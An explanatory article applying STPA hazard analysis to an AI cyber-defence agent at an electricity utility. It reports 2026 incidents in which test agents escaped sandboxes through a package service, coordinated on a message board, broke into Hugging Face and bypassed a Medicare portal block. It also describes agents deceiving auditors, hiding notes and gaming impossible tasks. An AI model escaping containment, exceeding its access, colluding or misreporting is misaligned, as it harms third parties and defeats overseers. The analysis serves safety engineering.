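A system can break down even when none of its parts has failed. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with car ferries in Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, which worked as designed, so the cars could not drive off and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks. A defensive agent could disable a utility in the same way, much as other security tools have disabled the systems they protect.

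Suppose the agent notices suspicious traffic on a gateway, a computer that relays readings and commands between the control room and a group of substations. It isolates the gateway, as the utility allows. But a storm has just brought down a line, and with the gateway isolated, staff can no longer cut the current. Three older methods would each have had difficulty predicting this.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and list how each part can fail and what would follow. Their table would include a gateway that loses power and an isolation tool that does not respond, but not a tool that isolates the chosen gateway on command, because that tool has not failed.

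A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as losing contact with a substation, and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. If engineers know how often each part fails, they can calculate how often the event will happen. Suppose the control room has two data links to a substation and each is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 50 minutes a year. But an agent that suspected the same intruder on both links would cut both. If it kept them both cut for nine hours a year, contact would be lost for about ten times as long as from random failures. Engineers could add the agent to the tree, but they would have no failure rate for it. As Leveson and Thomas point out, the calculation assumes that failures are random, which is not true of software or people.

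A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed, comes closer. A team goes through the design section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, asking how it could depart from what the designers intended. The team would consider "no readings from the substation", so it would probably notice the danger. But the designers intended the agent to isolate suspicious gateways, so the team has less reason to ask when doing so would be wrong.

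When Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analysed an AI coding agent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), they rejected all three methods for similar reasons. They added that HAZOP is not designed for an adversary who adapts. According to slides from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, FMEA covers harmless failures as well as dangerous ones, while STPA covers dangers that arise with or without a failure. The utility should still use FMEA for the springs and contacts in its breakers, because these parts wear out.

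Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. Leveson invented STPA, so this claim needs independent support. A simpler reason to use STPA on a defensive agent is that analysts use it to identify when a correctly executed command would be dangerous.

### The utility's losses and hazards

STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that explain why those actions might occur. At each step they can write safety constraints, which are statements of what must hold to keep the system safe. They can return to an earlier step whenever they find something missing.

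The utility starts with three losses.

- **L1:** Someone dies or is injured.
- **L2:** Customers lose more supply than the agreed limit.
- **L3:** Equipment suffers serious damage.

It then lists the states of its system that could lead to them, with the relevant losses in brackets.

- **H1:** Nobody is able to monitor and switch a substation. [L1, L2, L3]
- **H2:** Someone without authority can switch the electricity network. [L1, L2, L3]
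- **H3:** A line is live without working protection against faults. [L1, L3]
- **H4:** A line is live where people may touch it. [L1]

The agent could bring about H1 by revoking the account of the only engineer on call, or H3 by installing a patch that freezes a group of relays. The list includes neither cause, because at this stage the analysts want to leave room for causes they have not thought of. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level, since reviewers find gaps more easily in a short list. They also advise against the word "unsafe". A hazard such as "the network is in an unsafe state" does not tell engineers what to prevent.

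The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. H1 becomes "Somebody must be able to monitor and switch every substation at all times." A second constraint covers cases where the first one fails: "If nobody can, the utility must find out within one minute and regain control within thirty." Neither constraint specifies a backup radio or any other equipment, so engineers can look for the best solution.

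### The control structure

A control structure shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. Each person, team or program that makes decisions is a controller. It gives commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. It also has a process model, which is the information about the system that it uses to make decisions. A person's process model is what they believe about the system.

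A wrong process model can cause a loss even if every part works. Thomas (2024) shows this with a spacecraft landing on Mars. When its legs unfolded, they vibrated, and the sensors sent a signal that normally meant touchdown. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines, as it was supposed to do after touchdown, but the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

The example utility has two groups of people at the top of its structure. Control-room staff monitor the electricity network and send switching commands. The security team gives the agent its tasks, decides which machines it may touch and reads its reports. The agent is below the security team. It receives logs, alarms and a map of the computer network, and it can probe systems, isolate machines, revoke accounts and install patches.

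Ten gateways sit below the agent and the control-room staff, and each serves 20 substations. Switching commands go down through the gateways, and readings come back up. At the bottom, relays and breakers in the substations control the current. The developer is outside this chain of daily commands but can still change how the agent makes decisions by updating the model.

The approved list in the earlier example contained only office machines. Suppose the utility is considering adding the gateways, because an intruder in the control room's network would have to go through one to reach a breaker. The structure already shows two problems. The control-room staff and the agent both control the gateways but exchange no information, so the agent could isolate a gateway without warning the staff. The agent also receives no information about storms, fallen lines or crews at work, which determine whether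 isolating a gateway is dangerous.

Leveson and Thomas caution that a line on the diagram does not mean that instructions will be obeyed. The agent may misunderstand the security team's instructions, ignore them or, as the next section discusses, take an action that has no line on the diagram.

### Unsafe control actions

A control action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen: a controller may fail to take an action, take it when it should not, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Here is one example of each for the agent's action "isolate the gateway between control room and substations".

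| How the action is unsafe | Case at the example utility | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | The agent leaves the gateway connected while an intruder is sending commands through it to open breakers. | H2 |
| Taken when it should not be | The agent isolates the gateway when staff need it to cut the current in a fallen line and no crew is at the substation. | H1, H4 |
| Taken at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent isolates the gateway only after the intruder has opened breakers, so staff cannot close them from the control room. | H1 |
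| Held for the wrong duration | The agent keeps the gateway isolated overnight, although engineers removed the intruder that afternoon. | H1 |

The context matters in every row, because isolating a gateway may be the right response to an intruder but the wrong one in a storm. Leveson and Thomas therefore require each entry to name the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. The context must describe the actual state of the world, not the agent's belief about it. The entry "The agent isolates a gateway that it wrongly takes to be idle" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes, the agent's mistaken belief, and analysts who write it that way may stop looking for other causes.

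Leveson and Thomas would have the utility's engineers keep the storm case even though the substations have a backup radio link. The same storm may bring down the radio mast, and nobody would deliberately design an agent to cut off a gateway during a storm just because a backup exists.

For an agent with four powers, the analysts must consider 16 combinations, each of which can produce several unsafe cases or none. They must do the same for the people involved. Control-room staff might reconnect a gateway too soon, and the security team might be slow to stop an agent that is making mistakes.

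### Tracing one case to its causes

The next step is to explain why the agent would, for example, isolate a gateway while staff need it to deal with a fallen line. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller takes an unsafe action. The controller may fail physically, its decision rules may be flawed, another controller may give it a bad command, or its process model may be wrong. The utility's analysts come up with three scenarios.

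**An outdated network map.** Two days before the storm, a gateway broke down and engineers moved its traffic to a spare. The agent's map is updated only once a week, so it still shows the spare as unused. When the agent detects mildly suspicious traffic on the spare, it concludes that isolating the machine won't disrupt anything. The error comes from the agent's outdated process model, since every instruction it follows is sensible.

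In one scenario, an intruder has broken into the office network but cannot reach the breakers. The agent reads logs from that network, so the intruder forges entries that make a gateway appear infected and waits for bad weather. The agent then cuts off the control room, as the intruder intended. To find scenarios like this, Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to check whether an adversary could fake, alter, block or read each piece of feedback.

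An unclear instruction can lead the agent to act on equipment the security team didn't mean to include. Suppose the team finds an infected laptop and tells the agent to contain everything the laptop has touched. The team means office machines, but an engineer used the laptop to configure a gateway last month, so the agent includes the gateway.

These causes can combine. A forged alarm alone might only lead the agent to watch the gateway more closely, but a forged alarm and a map that shows the gateway as unused might together lead the agent to isolate it. Leveson and Thomas warn against simply listing causes because a list hides how they interact. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, has since proposed a more formal way to write scenarios, meant to help analysts who get stuck and to make gaps easier to see.

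Analysts must also look for cases where a controller makes the right decision but the system does not carry it out. Suppose the agent learns about the storm and tries to reconnect the gateway it has just isolated. If the command has to travel through that gateway, it will never arrive, and an engineer will have to drive out and reconnect the gateway by hand.

One of the four reasons is harder to examine in an AI agent than in older equipment. Engineers can read a brake controller's decision rules and look for mistakes, but they cannot do this with an agent whose decisions come from a trained model. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, in which controllers learn by trial and error. It argues that the usual steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained ones. At the utility, analysts would have to observe the agent in many simulated storms,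 and they could still miss a hazardous combination of conditions.

### A constraint that engineers can test

Reversing the unsafe action gives a first constraint: "The agent must not isolate a gateway while staff need it to switch a substation." This is correct but hard to enforce, because the agent does not know what staff need. All three scenarios also corrupt the agent's judgement, so a constraint that relies on that judgement would fail in exactly these cases. The utility therefore moves the decision to someone who knows about the storm:

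> The isolation tool must not isolate a gateway until the control-room operator on duty has approved it. The request must list the affected substations, identified from live traffic rather than the stored map. The approval expires after five minutes.

Engineers can test this constraint on a bench with a spare gateway and a copy of the isolation tool. They give the agent an outdated map, then forged logs, then the ambiguous instruction about the laptop. The test passes if the tool never isolates the gateway without approval and every request lists the right substations. The engineers must also send the isolation command directly to the tool, because the gateway would stay connected anyway if the agent never tried to isolate it. Leveson and Thomas recommend deriving tests from scenarios in this way.

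The operator may still approve a bad request. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar weakness in their study of a coding agent, where a human reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code. The explanation influences what even a careful reviewer with plenty of time expects to find. The utility's request should therefore list the affected substations before giving the agent's reasons.

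The constraint also worsens the hazard in another row of the table, because an intruder can keep opening breakers while the agent waits for approval. The utility needs a second constraint on how quickly the operator responds, say within two minutes, and should test it with an unannounced drill at three in the morning. If an intruder could open every breaker behind the gateway in 30 seconds, two minutes would be too long.

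If an intruder attacks during a storm, no decision about the gateway is safe. Better judgement by the agent or the operator would not solve this. An analysis that finds such a conflict before deployment is worth doing, because the utility would have to change the design, for instance by giving staff a separate route to the breakers that the intruder cannot use.

### Mylius's study of an AI company's agent

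*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tests whether STPA could strengthen safety cases for advanced AI. Mylius found no detailed account of a systematic method in AI companies' safety frameworks, which mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify risks. He applied STPA to a safety case sketch published by Korbak and colleagues, about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send the company's confidential code to outsiders.

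Mylius listed six losses and began with 18 hazards from a threat model, four of which appear in the paper. He followed one hazard, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, through the remaining steps. He then selected four of the unsafe control actions he found and worked out one loss scenario for each. He chose them to show a variety of causes and does not claim that they are the most important. He gives no total for the unsafe actions or the scenarios, so readers cannot tell from the study how much a full analysis would find.

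The scenarios show the kind of problem such an analysis would find. In one, staff detect an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down because the company is under pressure to finish its research, and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nobody checks whether it worked. In a third, the agent persuades a human auditor that malicious work is harmless. In the fourth, the agent hides notes to itself in files it is allowed to edit.

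According to Mylius, a safety case that addressed these causes would give more assurance than the original sketch, which was not meant to be exhaustive. He does not claim that only STPA could have found the causes. STPA gave a reason to look at the company as well as the model. No test of the model would reveal that a research manager can overrule a security officer. The example utility might have the same problem if its security team needed a director's permission to stop the agent and the director was asleep.

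All four hazards that Mylius publishes describe something the agent does, but Leveson and Thomas ask in their handbook for states of the whole system. A system-level hazard such as "confidential code is available outside the company" would also cover an employee who carelessly publishes the agent's work. Mylius also treats "vulnerability" in his glossary as the security term for "hazard", which conflicts with NIST's definition. A utility that adopted this usage might mistake a list of software flaws for a hazard analysis.

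Mylius also describes how to build a safety case from the results. The top claim rests on claims that each loss will not occur, and each of these rests on claims about the hazards behind it. The argument then works down through the control actions, the ways they could be unsafe and the scenarios that explain them, to evidence that a particular measure works. In the utility's case, the bench test supports the claim that the agent cannot isolate a gateway without approval, which supports the claim that somebody can always switch every substation. If engineers later replace the isolation tool, they can follow these links to find the claims that need new evidence.

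The study covers only one threat, considers only the period after deployment and relies on a published scenario, not a real company's system. Mylius acknowledges that critics may find the method slow, expensive or subjective. On cost, he points to a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. If they had known about these defects earlier, they could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Thomas co-wrote the report on that pilot, so it is not independent evidence for his method. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a small trial on a real system, record its cost and compare the results with what they already know.

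### How complete the list can be

Leveson and Thomas say that their four categories of unsafe control action are provably complete. Even if they are right, the utility's list may still be incomplete. Analysts using the categories will ask when isolating a gateway would be dangerous, but they still have to think of the storm. They also have to draw a complete diagram, including the password server that the control room shares with the office.

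Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. Their analysis of a coding agent has three controllers and eight hazards, but another team might have drawn the monitoring system as a separate controller and found other problems. They found that an order to stop the agent can arrive too late even when everyone follows the rules, because the procedure for giving the order takes too long.

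The utility could turn this variation into evidence by having two teams do the analysis separately. Suppose one team finds 40 unsafe actions, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's list. If its 30 are also 60% of all the unsafe actions, the total is about 50. The two teams together have found 46, so they have probably missed about four. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams will tend to miss the unsafe actions that are hardest to find. If they both work from a network diagram that omits the password server, their close agreement will be misleading.

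AI could do some of the work. Mylius expects that dividing the analysis into small, well-defined steps will make it easier for language models to help. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to suggest loss scenarios and another to group them, but warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that analyses hazards. One hazard it finds is that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system. At the utility, an intruder who edited the substation documents might keep a hazard off the list before the agent was switched on. A second AI model reading the same documents would not help, so people who know the substations should check the descriptions first.

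STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each hazard is. The utility needs such estimates to compare its risks with HSE's limits. It may also be tempted to drop scenarios that sound far-fetched. Leveson and Thomas report that people on real projects have dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely, and that using STPA later revealed reasonable ways for them to occur. The utility should keep a far-fetched scenario on the list until it has evidence against it, especially if an intruder could cause it deliberately.

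Finally, the method is better at finding dangerous decisions than at noticing slow changes. Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to the same coding agent. To look for slow changes, they used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in the way people and systems work can combine. They describe how controls might weaken over months as staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to detect anything and review more work in the same amount of time. Each change may be reasonable, but they all reduce the margin for error. The researchers worked from public documents and did not observe this at any company. At the utility, the operator who has approved 50 harmless requests to isolate a gateway may approve the next one without reading the list of substations.

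## Hazards that arise when an agent acts beyond its assigned tasks

The utility's analysts counted 16 combinations of the agent's powers and the ways an action can be unsafe. Their count relies on an assumption behind most hazard analysis, that analysts know every action a controller can take. This is reasonable for a pump controller, which can start the pump, stop it or change its speed, and cannot gain new actions such as opening a valve it isn't wired to.

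An agent that is good at finding flaws may be able to do more than its permissions allow, but the control structure shows only the permissions. For example, if the utility's agent finds a way into the billing system while looking for a patch, it can change customers' bills even though nobody authorized it to. Several incidents in 2026 show what an analysis based on permissions can miss.

### What happened in 2026

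In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. They could install software from an internal package service. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

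OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it was isolated, but some staff had seen evidence that it was not. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alarm led responders to the agents' activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents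 hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of May and June comes mainly from the company.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations when their task was to retrieve a hidden string from a fictional company's machines. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional company's name and reached several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it obtained to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

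Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the string. Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra, provided the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet without either of them knowing.

In the third case, which occurred in June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia, a task unrelated to security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that this was during a model evaluation. The agent used a portal where researchers look up statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare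 web portal*. It obtained non-public data and read parts of the portal's internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Ministers called the impact relatively minor.

The agent needed the internet for its research, so the portal's own access controls had to prevent unauthorized access. Nobody noticed that those controls had failed until OpenAI reviewed old runs in August. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a hearing that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not emailed the agency that runs the portal.

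A hazard analysis would have needed at least these entries to cover the three cases:

| Case | Entry needed | Why analysts could easily omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A test agent uses the package service to contact outside systems or agents working on other tasks. | The service is there to supply software. |
| Anthropic's tests | A test agent attacks a machine outside the exercise while its network has a route to the internet. | The instructions say there is no internet access. |
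| Medicare portal | A research agent gets round a website's refusal to provide data. | Looking up health spending is not a security task. |

According to its technical report, OpenAI had listed unauthorised network traffic as a risk and designed controls against it. Listing only "the agent reaches the internet" would therefore not have been enough. Analysts also had to examine the package service as a possible way out. In Anthropic's case, they would have had to follow Leveson and Thomas's rule that the context describes the actual state of the world, which meant checking the belief that the network had no internet access.

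The example utility's list has a similar gap, because none of its three losses covers damage to other people's computers. Its analysts should add a loss, L4, "The agent harms another organisation's systems or data", and a hazard, H5, "The agent has access to a system outside its scope."

### Alignment or ordinary security?

A model is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend and respects the limits they set. An essay on these incidents in AI as Normal Technology reports that AI safety researchers have mostly seen them as failures of alignment, and expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to conceal their reasoning. Security practitioners have mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions.

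Anthropic's tests offer some support for the alignment reading. In all four runs where Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. OpenAI found that one of the training runs for its main Hugging Face model had reinforced increasingly complex cheating.

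*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues from a security perspective that calling the models "rogue" shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment. In this view, the models did as instructed, and the operators had not reliably enforced any boundaries. This explanation fits Anthropic's tests, where the connection was open, better than the Medicare case, where the portal blocked the agent and the agent bypassed the block.

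CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considers the Hugging Face breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. Anthropic, by contrast, regards its own incidents as closer to operational failures, a conclusion that reflects better on its models. An essay from AI as Normal Technology takes a middle position, arguing that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem.

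The utility's analysts can write the entry for an unsafe action without settling this dispute, because the entry records only what the agent does and under what conditions. The two readings matter when the analysts look for causes. Suppose the entry is "The agent changes a gateway's settings without authorisation." On the alignment reading, the agent may know that the gateway is out of scope and change it anyway to finish a task. The utility would then need evidence about how the agent behaves, including when nobody seems to be watching. On the security reading, an engineer may have opened a firewall rule during a repair and forgotten to close it. The utility can detect this by checking the firewall.

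Analysts should write both an alignment scenario and a security scenario. Otherwise, they might trust a well-behaved agent behind an open firewall because they considered only alignment, or trust a firewall with a flaw that the agent can find because they considered only security.

### Start from what the agent could reach

Analysts cannot list every route an agent might take, because some depend on undiscovered flaws, so they instead list the places where it could do serious harm. At the utility, these include the control room, the ten gateways, the 200 substations and the password server that the control room uses. For each place, they assume the agent has got in and ask what it could do there. Then they work backwards to find the barriers it would have to get past.

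Suppose the agent is allowed to use a library of software patches. Engineers copy patches from the library to a laptop, which they also use to configure the gateways. The utility rates the skill needed for each step on a scale from 1 to 10. Getting from the library to the laptop requires skill level 4, and getting from the laptop to the gateways requires level 2. The only other route to the gateways goes directly through the firewall and requires level 7.

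An agent can follow a route if it has enough skill for the hardest step, and it needs only one route. So the skill needed to reach a target is

*minimum over all routes (maximum difficulty of any step on the route)*.

Reaching the gateways takes a skill of 4 through the laptop or 7 through the firewall, so the required skill is 4. An agent with a skill of 3 cannot reach any of the gateways. If an update raises its skill to 4, it can reach all ten, and through them 200 substations, even though nobody has changed its permissions. If the utility then secures the laptop so that getting onto it takes a skill of 9, the required skill rises only to 7, because the firewall is now the easier route.

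Blocking the known routes may not stop agents from finding others. OpenAI's staff blocked the routes they knew about on 5 and 6 July, and testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to reach the internet and had rebuilt their message board.

No utility has a reliable scale of this kind, and a low test score does not prove that a barrier will hold. The utility should therefore assume that the agent can get past any barrier made only of software, unless it has good evidence otherwise. Applying this assumption to every machine in the company would make the list too long to use, so analysts can drop places where even full access would not lead to one of the listed losses.

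### Treat the agent as a possible adversary

In security-focused STPA, often called STPA-Sec, analysts also ask how someone could deliberately cause an unsafe control action. They usually consider intruders, but the utility's analysts should consider the agent itself too.

The control-room operator decides whether to approve a gateway isolation based on a list of the affected substations. To get approval, the agent could try to alter that list so that no substation appeared to depend on the gateway. If it succeeded, the operator would approve the request in good faith. The bench tests with old maps and forged logs would not reveal this weakness, because they rely on the tool compiling the list correctly. The utility should therefore compile the list on a separate machine that the agent cannot change.

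An agent can exceed its assigned tasks without being malicious. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some agents had already found the hidden string but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly thought the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

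The utility could easily give its agent an impossible task, such as fixing every serious flaw in the utility's relays when the maker of one old relay no longer issues patches. The agent might look for a patch in the maker's private files, or edit the scan results to remove the flaw from the report. The utility should therefore let the agent mark a task as impossible and stop, without counting this as a failure. OpenAI says it is expanding its training to reward models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

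It is useful to ask what a hostile agent could do, because an agent that is confused or determined to finish its task can take the same actions. Some object that imagining a hostile agent invites far-fetched stories. Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. These are good reasons not to treat hostility as the most likely cause when an agent goes beyond its assigned tasks.

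### Add other agents and outside organisations

The example utility's control structure contains one agent, but a utility might use one to search for flaws, another to install patches and a third to watch for intruders. Analysts need to consider whether these agents can exchange information without being asked to.

In the Hugging Face case, agents shared passwords and techniques, so one agent's discovery could help many others. For the skill calculation above, this means no single agent has to be capable of every step. Agents could also influence one another's decisions. One agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part.

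It is more practical to diagram the services that agents share, such as a package store, a ticket system or a log, than to draw a line between every pair of agents, because 1,200 agents would need 719,400 lines. The next step is to ask what agents could leave in each service for others to find. At the utility, the agent that searches for flaws might write "approved for tonight" in a repair ticket. If the patching agent took this as permission, a relay could go out of service without an engineer's approval. The patching tool should accept approval only from a named person, through a channel that no agent can write to. Cyber Shield's planned federated agents would make this problem harder, because communicating with one another is part of their work.

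Outside organisations belong in the structure too, because they may suffer the harm or be the first to notice it. The Medicare case shows what can happen if nobody has planned how to warn them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI has recorded the June breach internally.
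- **10 September:** It emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, provides for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff see the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learns of the breach.

The warning took about twelve weeks to reach Services Australia and another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The utility could not manage a spreading fault if warnings took that long. It should agree on emergency contacts with the developer, its equipment suppliers, neighbouring distributors and the national grid operator, then test them at night. The Australian government plans to require AI companies to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator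 after OpenAI breach*. This requirement would help, but the utility would still need someone to read the report and act on it.

### Repeat the analysis when the agent becomes more capable

A longer time limit, a new tool or a second agent can justify a review by the utility's analysts, even if the model stays the same. If they repeated their work only when the developer released a larger model, they would miss some important changes in how models are trained and run. The model behind most of the Hugging Face activity was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and better at working with other agents. The agents mainly responsible also used an unusually large amount of reasoning effort.

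OpenAI warns in its technical report that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap. If one engineer at the utility connects the patch library to a laptop and another later lets that laptop configure gateways, neither change may look dangerous by itself. OpenAI recommends using AI agents to test continuously whether important protections still work. Such an agent could itself freeze an old controller or go beyond its scope, so the utility's analysts would have to add it to the control structure before using it.

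In each review, the analysts should recheck the list of places where the agent could do harm to see whether any barrier has become easier to pass. They need to start over only if the losses or the layout of the system have changed. If the developer updates the model several times a year, a limited review is also more likely to get done than a full one.

### Five dimensions of risk

Analysts who use STPA to examine a control structure may still leave out influences from outside it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) offers a set of prompts for finding these influences. It examines research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure and groups the risks by how they arise, spread and escape control.

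| Dimension | What it covers | Question for the example utility |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New attack and defence abilities that AI makes possible | What could the agent reach after its latest update? |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways to compromise the AI through its data, model or suppliers | Who can edit the documents that the agent reads? |
| Cross-system propagation | Failures that spread through shared models, data or automated decisions | Would the same bad update affect neighbouring distributors? |
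| Control authority | Loss of effective human control, for instance because staff trust the AI too readily or it acts too fast | Can a busy operator judge a request properly during a storm? |
| Response capacity | An organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover from failures | Who can stop the agent at three in the morning? |

Their electricity-grid scenario shows how these risks can combine. A company that runs a high-voltage network uses an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise operators. The assistant reads manuals, network notes and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources or with a model update, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks plausible but is unsafe. A rushed operator who has already dealt with many alarms accepts it. The action may change protection settings or put more load on neighbouring systems.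 Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays the response.

Thapa and colleagues argue that classifying this as data poisoning or a supply-chain attack, as a security specialist might, does not explain why tampering with one source threatens the wider network. In their scenario, the shared information spreads the error, time pressure weakens the operator's judgement, and unclear responsibilities between the company and its supplier slow the recovery.

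The scenario also matters because the agent's advice leads to an unsafe switching action even though the agent has no permission to operate a switch. The utility's analysts should therefore consider actions that people may take on the agent's advice, as well as those the agent could take itself. If the agent recommends delaying a repair and the engineer agrees, the outcome may be the same as if the agent had cancelled the work.

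The scenario is only an illustration, and Thapa and colleagues do not estimate how often such an event would occur. The five dimensions also overlap. A slow response to a bad recommendation, for example, could fall under either control authority or response capacity. The utility can still use the dimensions to check its STPA results. If no entry deals with suppliers or neighbouring companies, the analysts have probably drawn the control structure too narrowly.

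Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment" as a way to reduce these risks. An organisation limits an AI system's authority, connections and potential for damage. It may isolate the system, require human approval and keep a way to undo changes. OpenAI's sandbox had some of these limits, but the agents got out through the service that let them install software.

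## Limits on what the agent can reach and change

The second premise of the utility's safety case is that the agent's authority is limited enough that any harm it does will be small and recoverable. This has to hold however badly the agent behaves, so the utility cannot support it with evidence that the agent usually behaves well.

"Small" and "recoverable" need figures before anyone can test them. Suppose a faulty patch makes one gateway open the breakers in all 20 of its substations, and staff cannot close them remotely. The utility has ten crews, and each needs 45 minutes to reach a substation and restore it by hand, so restoring all 20 takes 90 minutes. If the patch did the same at all ten of the utility's gateways, restoring power would take 15 hours. A resident whose ventilator has a four-hour battery could get through a 90-minute blackout but not a 15-hour one. The utility might therefore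 limit any outage the agent could cause to one gateway's substations, restored within two hours.

### Bounded deployment

Thapa and colleagues recommend bounded deployment as the default for any action that is high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible. Bounded deployment limits the agent's authority, its connections and the damage it can do.

The utility restricts the agent's permissions so that it can disable an ordinary office account but not the account of the engineer on call. It also restricts the agent's connections, so the agent cannot reach some machines whatever its permissions. The utility favours actions that staff can undo and requires a person to approve serious actions.

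Reversibility is easy to overestimate. Staff can reconnect a gateway in minutes, but someone could touch a live line and die before they do. Small actions also add up. Disabling one account is a nuisance, but disabling 40 in a minute could leave nobody able to log in and restore them. The utility therefore needs limits on the total number of actions as well as on each action, and the agent's tools must enforce both, because an agent that has misjudged 40 accounts will probably also misjudge whether to stop.

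### What the allied agencies recommend

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the main official advice on AI near physical equipment. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, wrote it with seven other agencies, including Britain's NCSC. It is non-binding guidance for owners and operators.

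The agencies warn that AI can invent plausible but false information and may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions by itself. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, meaning decisions about physical safety. They do not rule out defensive agents, and their overview of AI in industry places autonomous defence of office and OT systems on the business network. The utility therefore has to work out which of its agent's actions are safety decisions. Isolating a gateway for security reasons during a storm can stop staff from cutting the current in a fallen line, so on a cautious reading a person has to make that decision.

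CISA and ASD's ACSC also prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI, so the AI needs no standing access to that network. The utility can do this with a one-way link, a device whose hardware carries data in only one direction. The agent would receive logs and readings from the control room but could send nothing back. In the earlier design, the agent sent a command to the isolation tool, which waited for approval. With a one-way link, the agent's request would instead appear on a separate screen connected to the office network, and the operator would isolate the gateway with a tool that the agent cannot reach.

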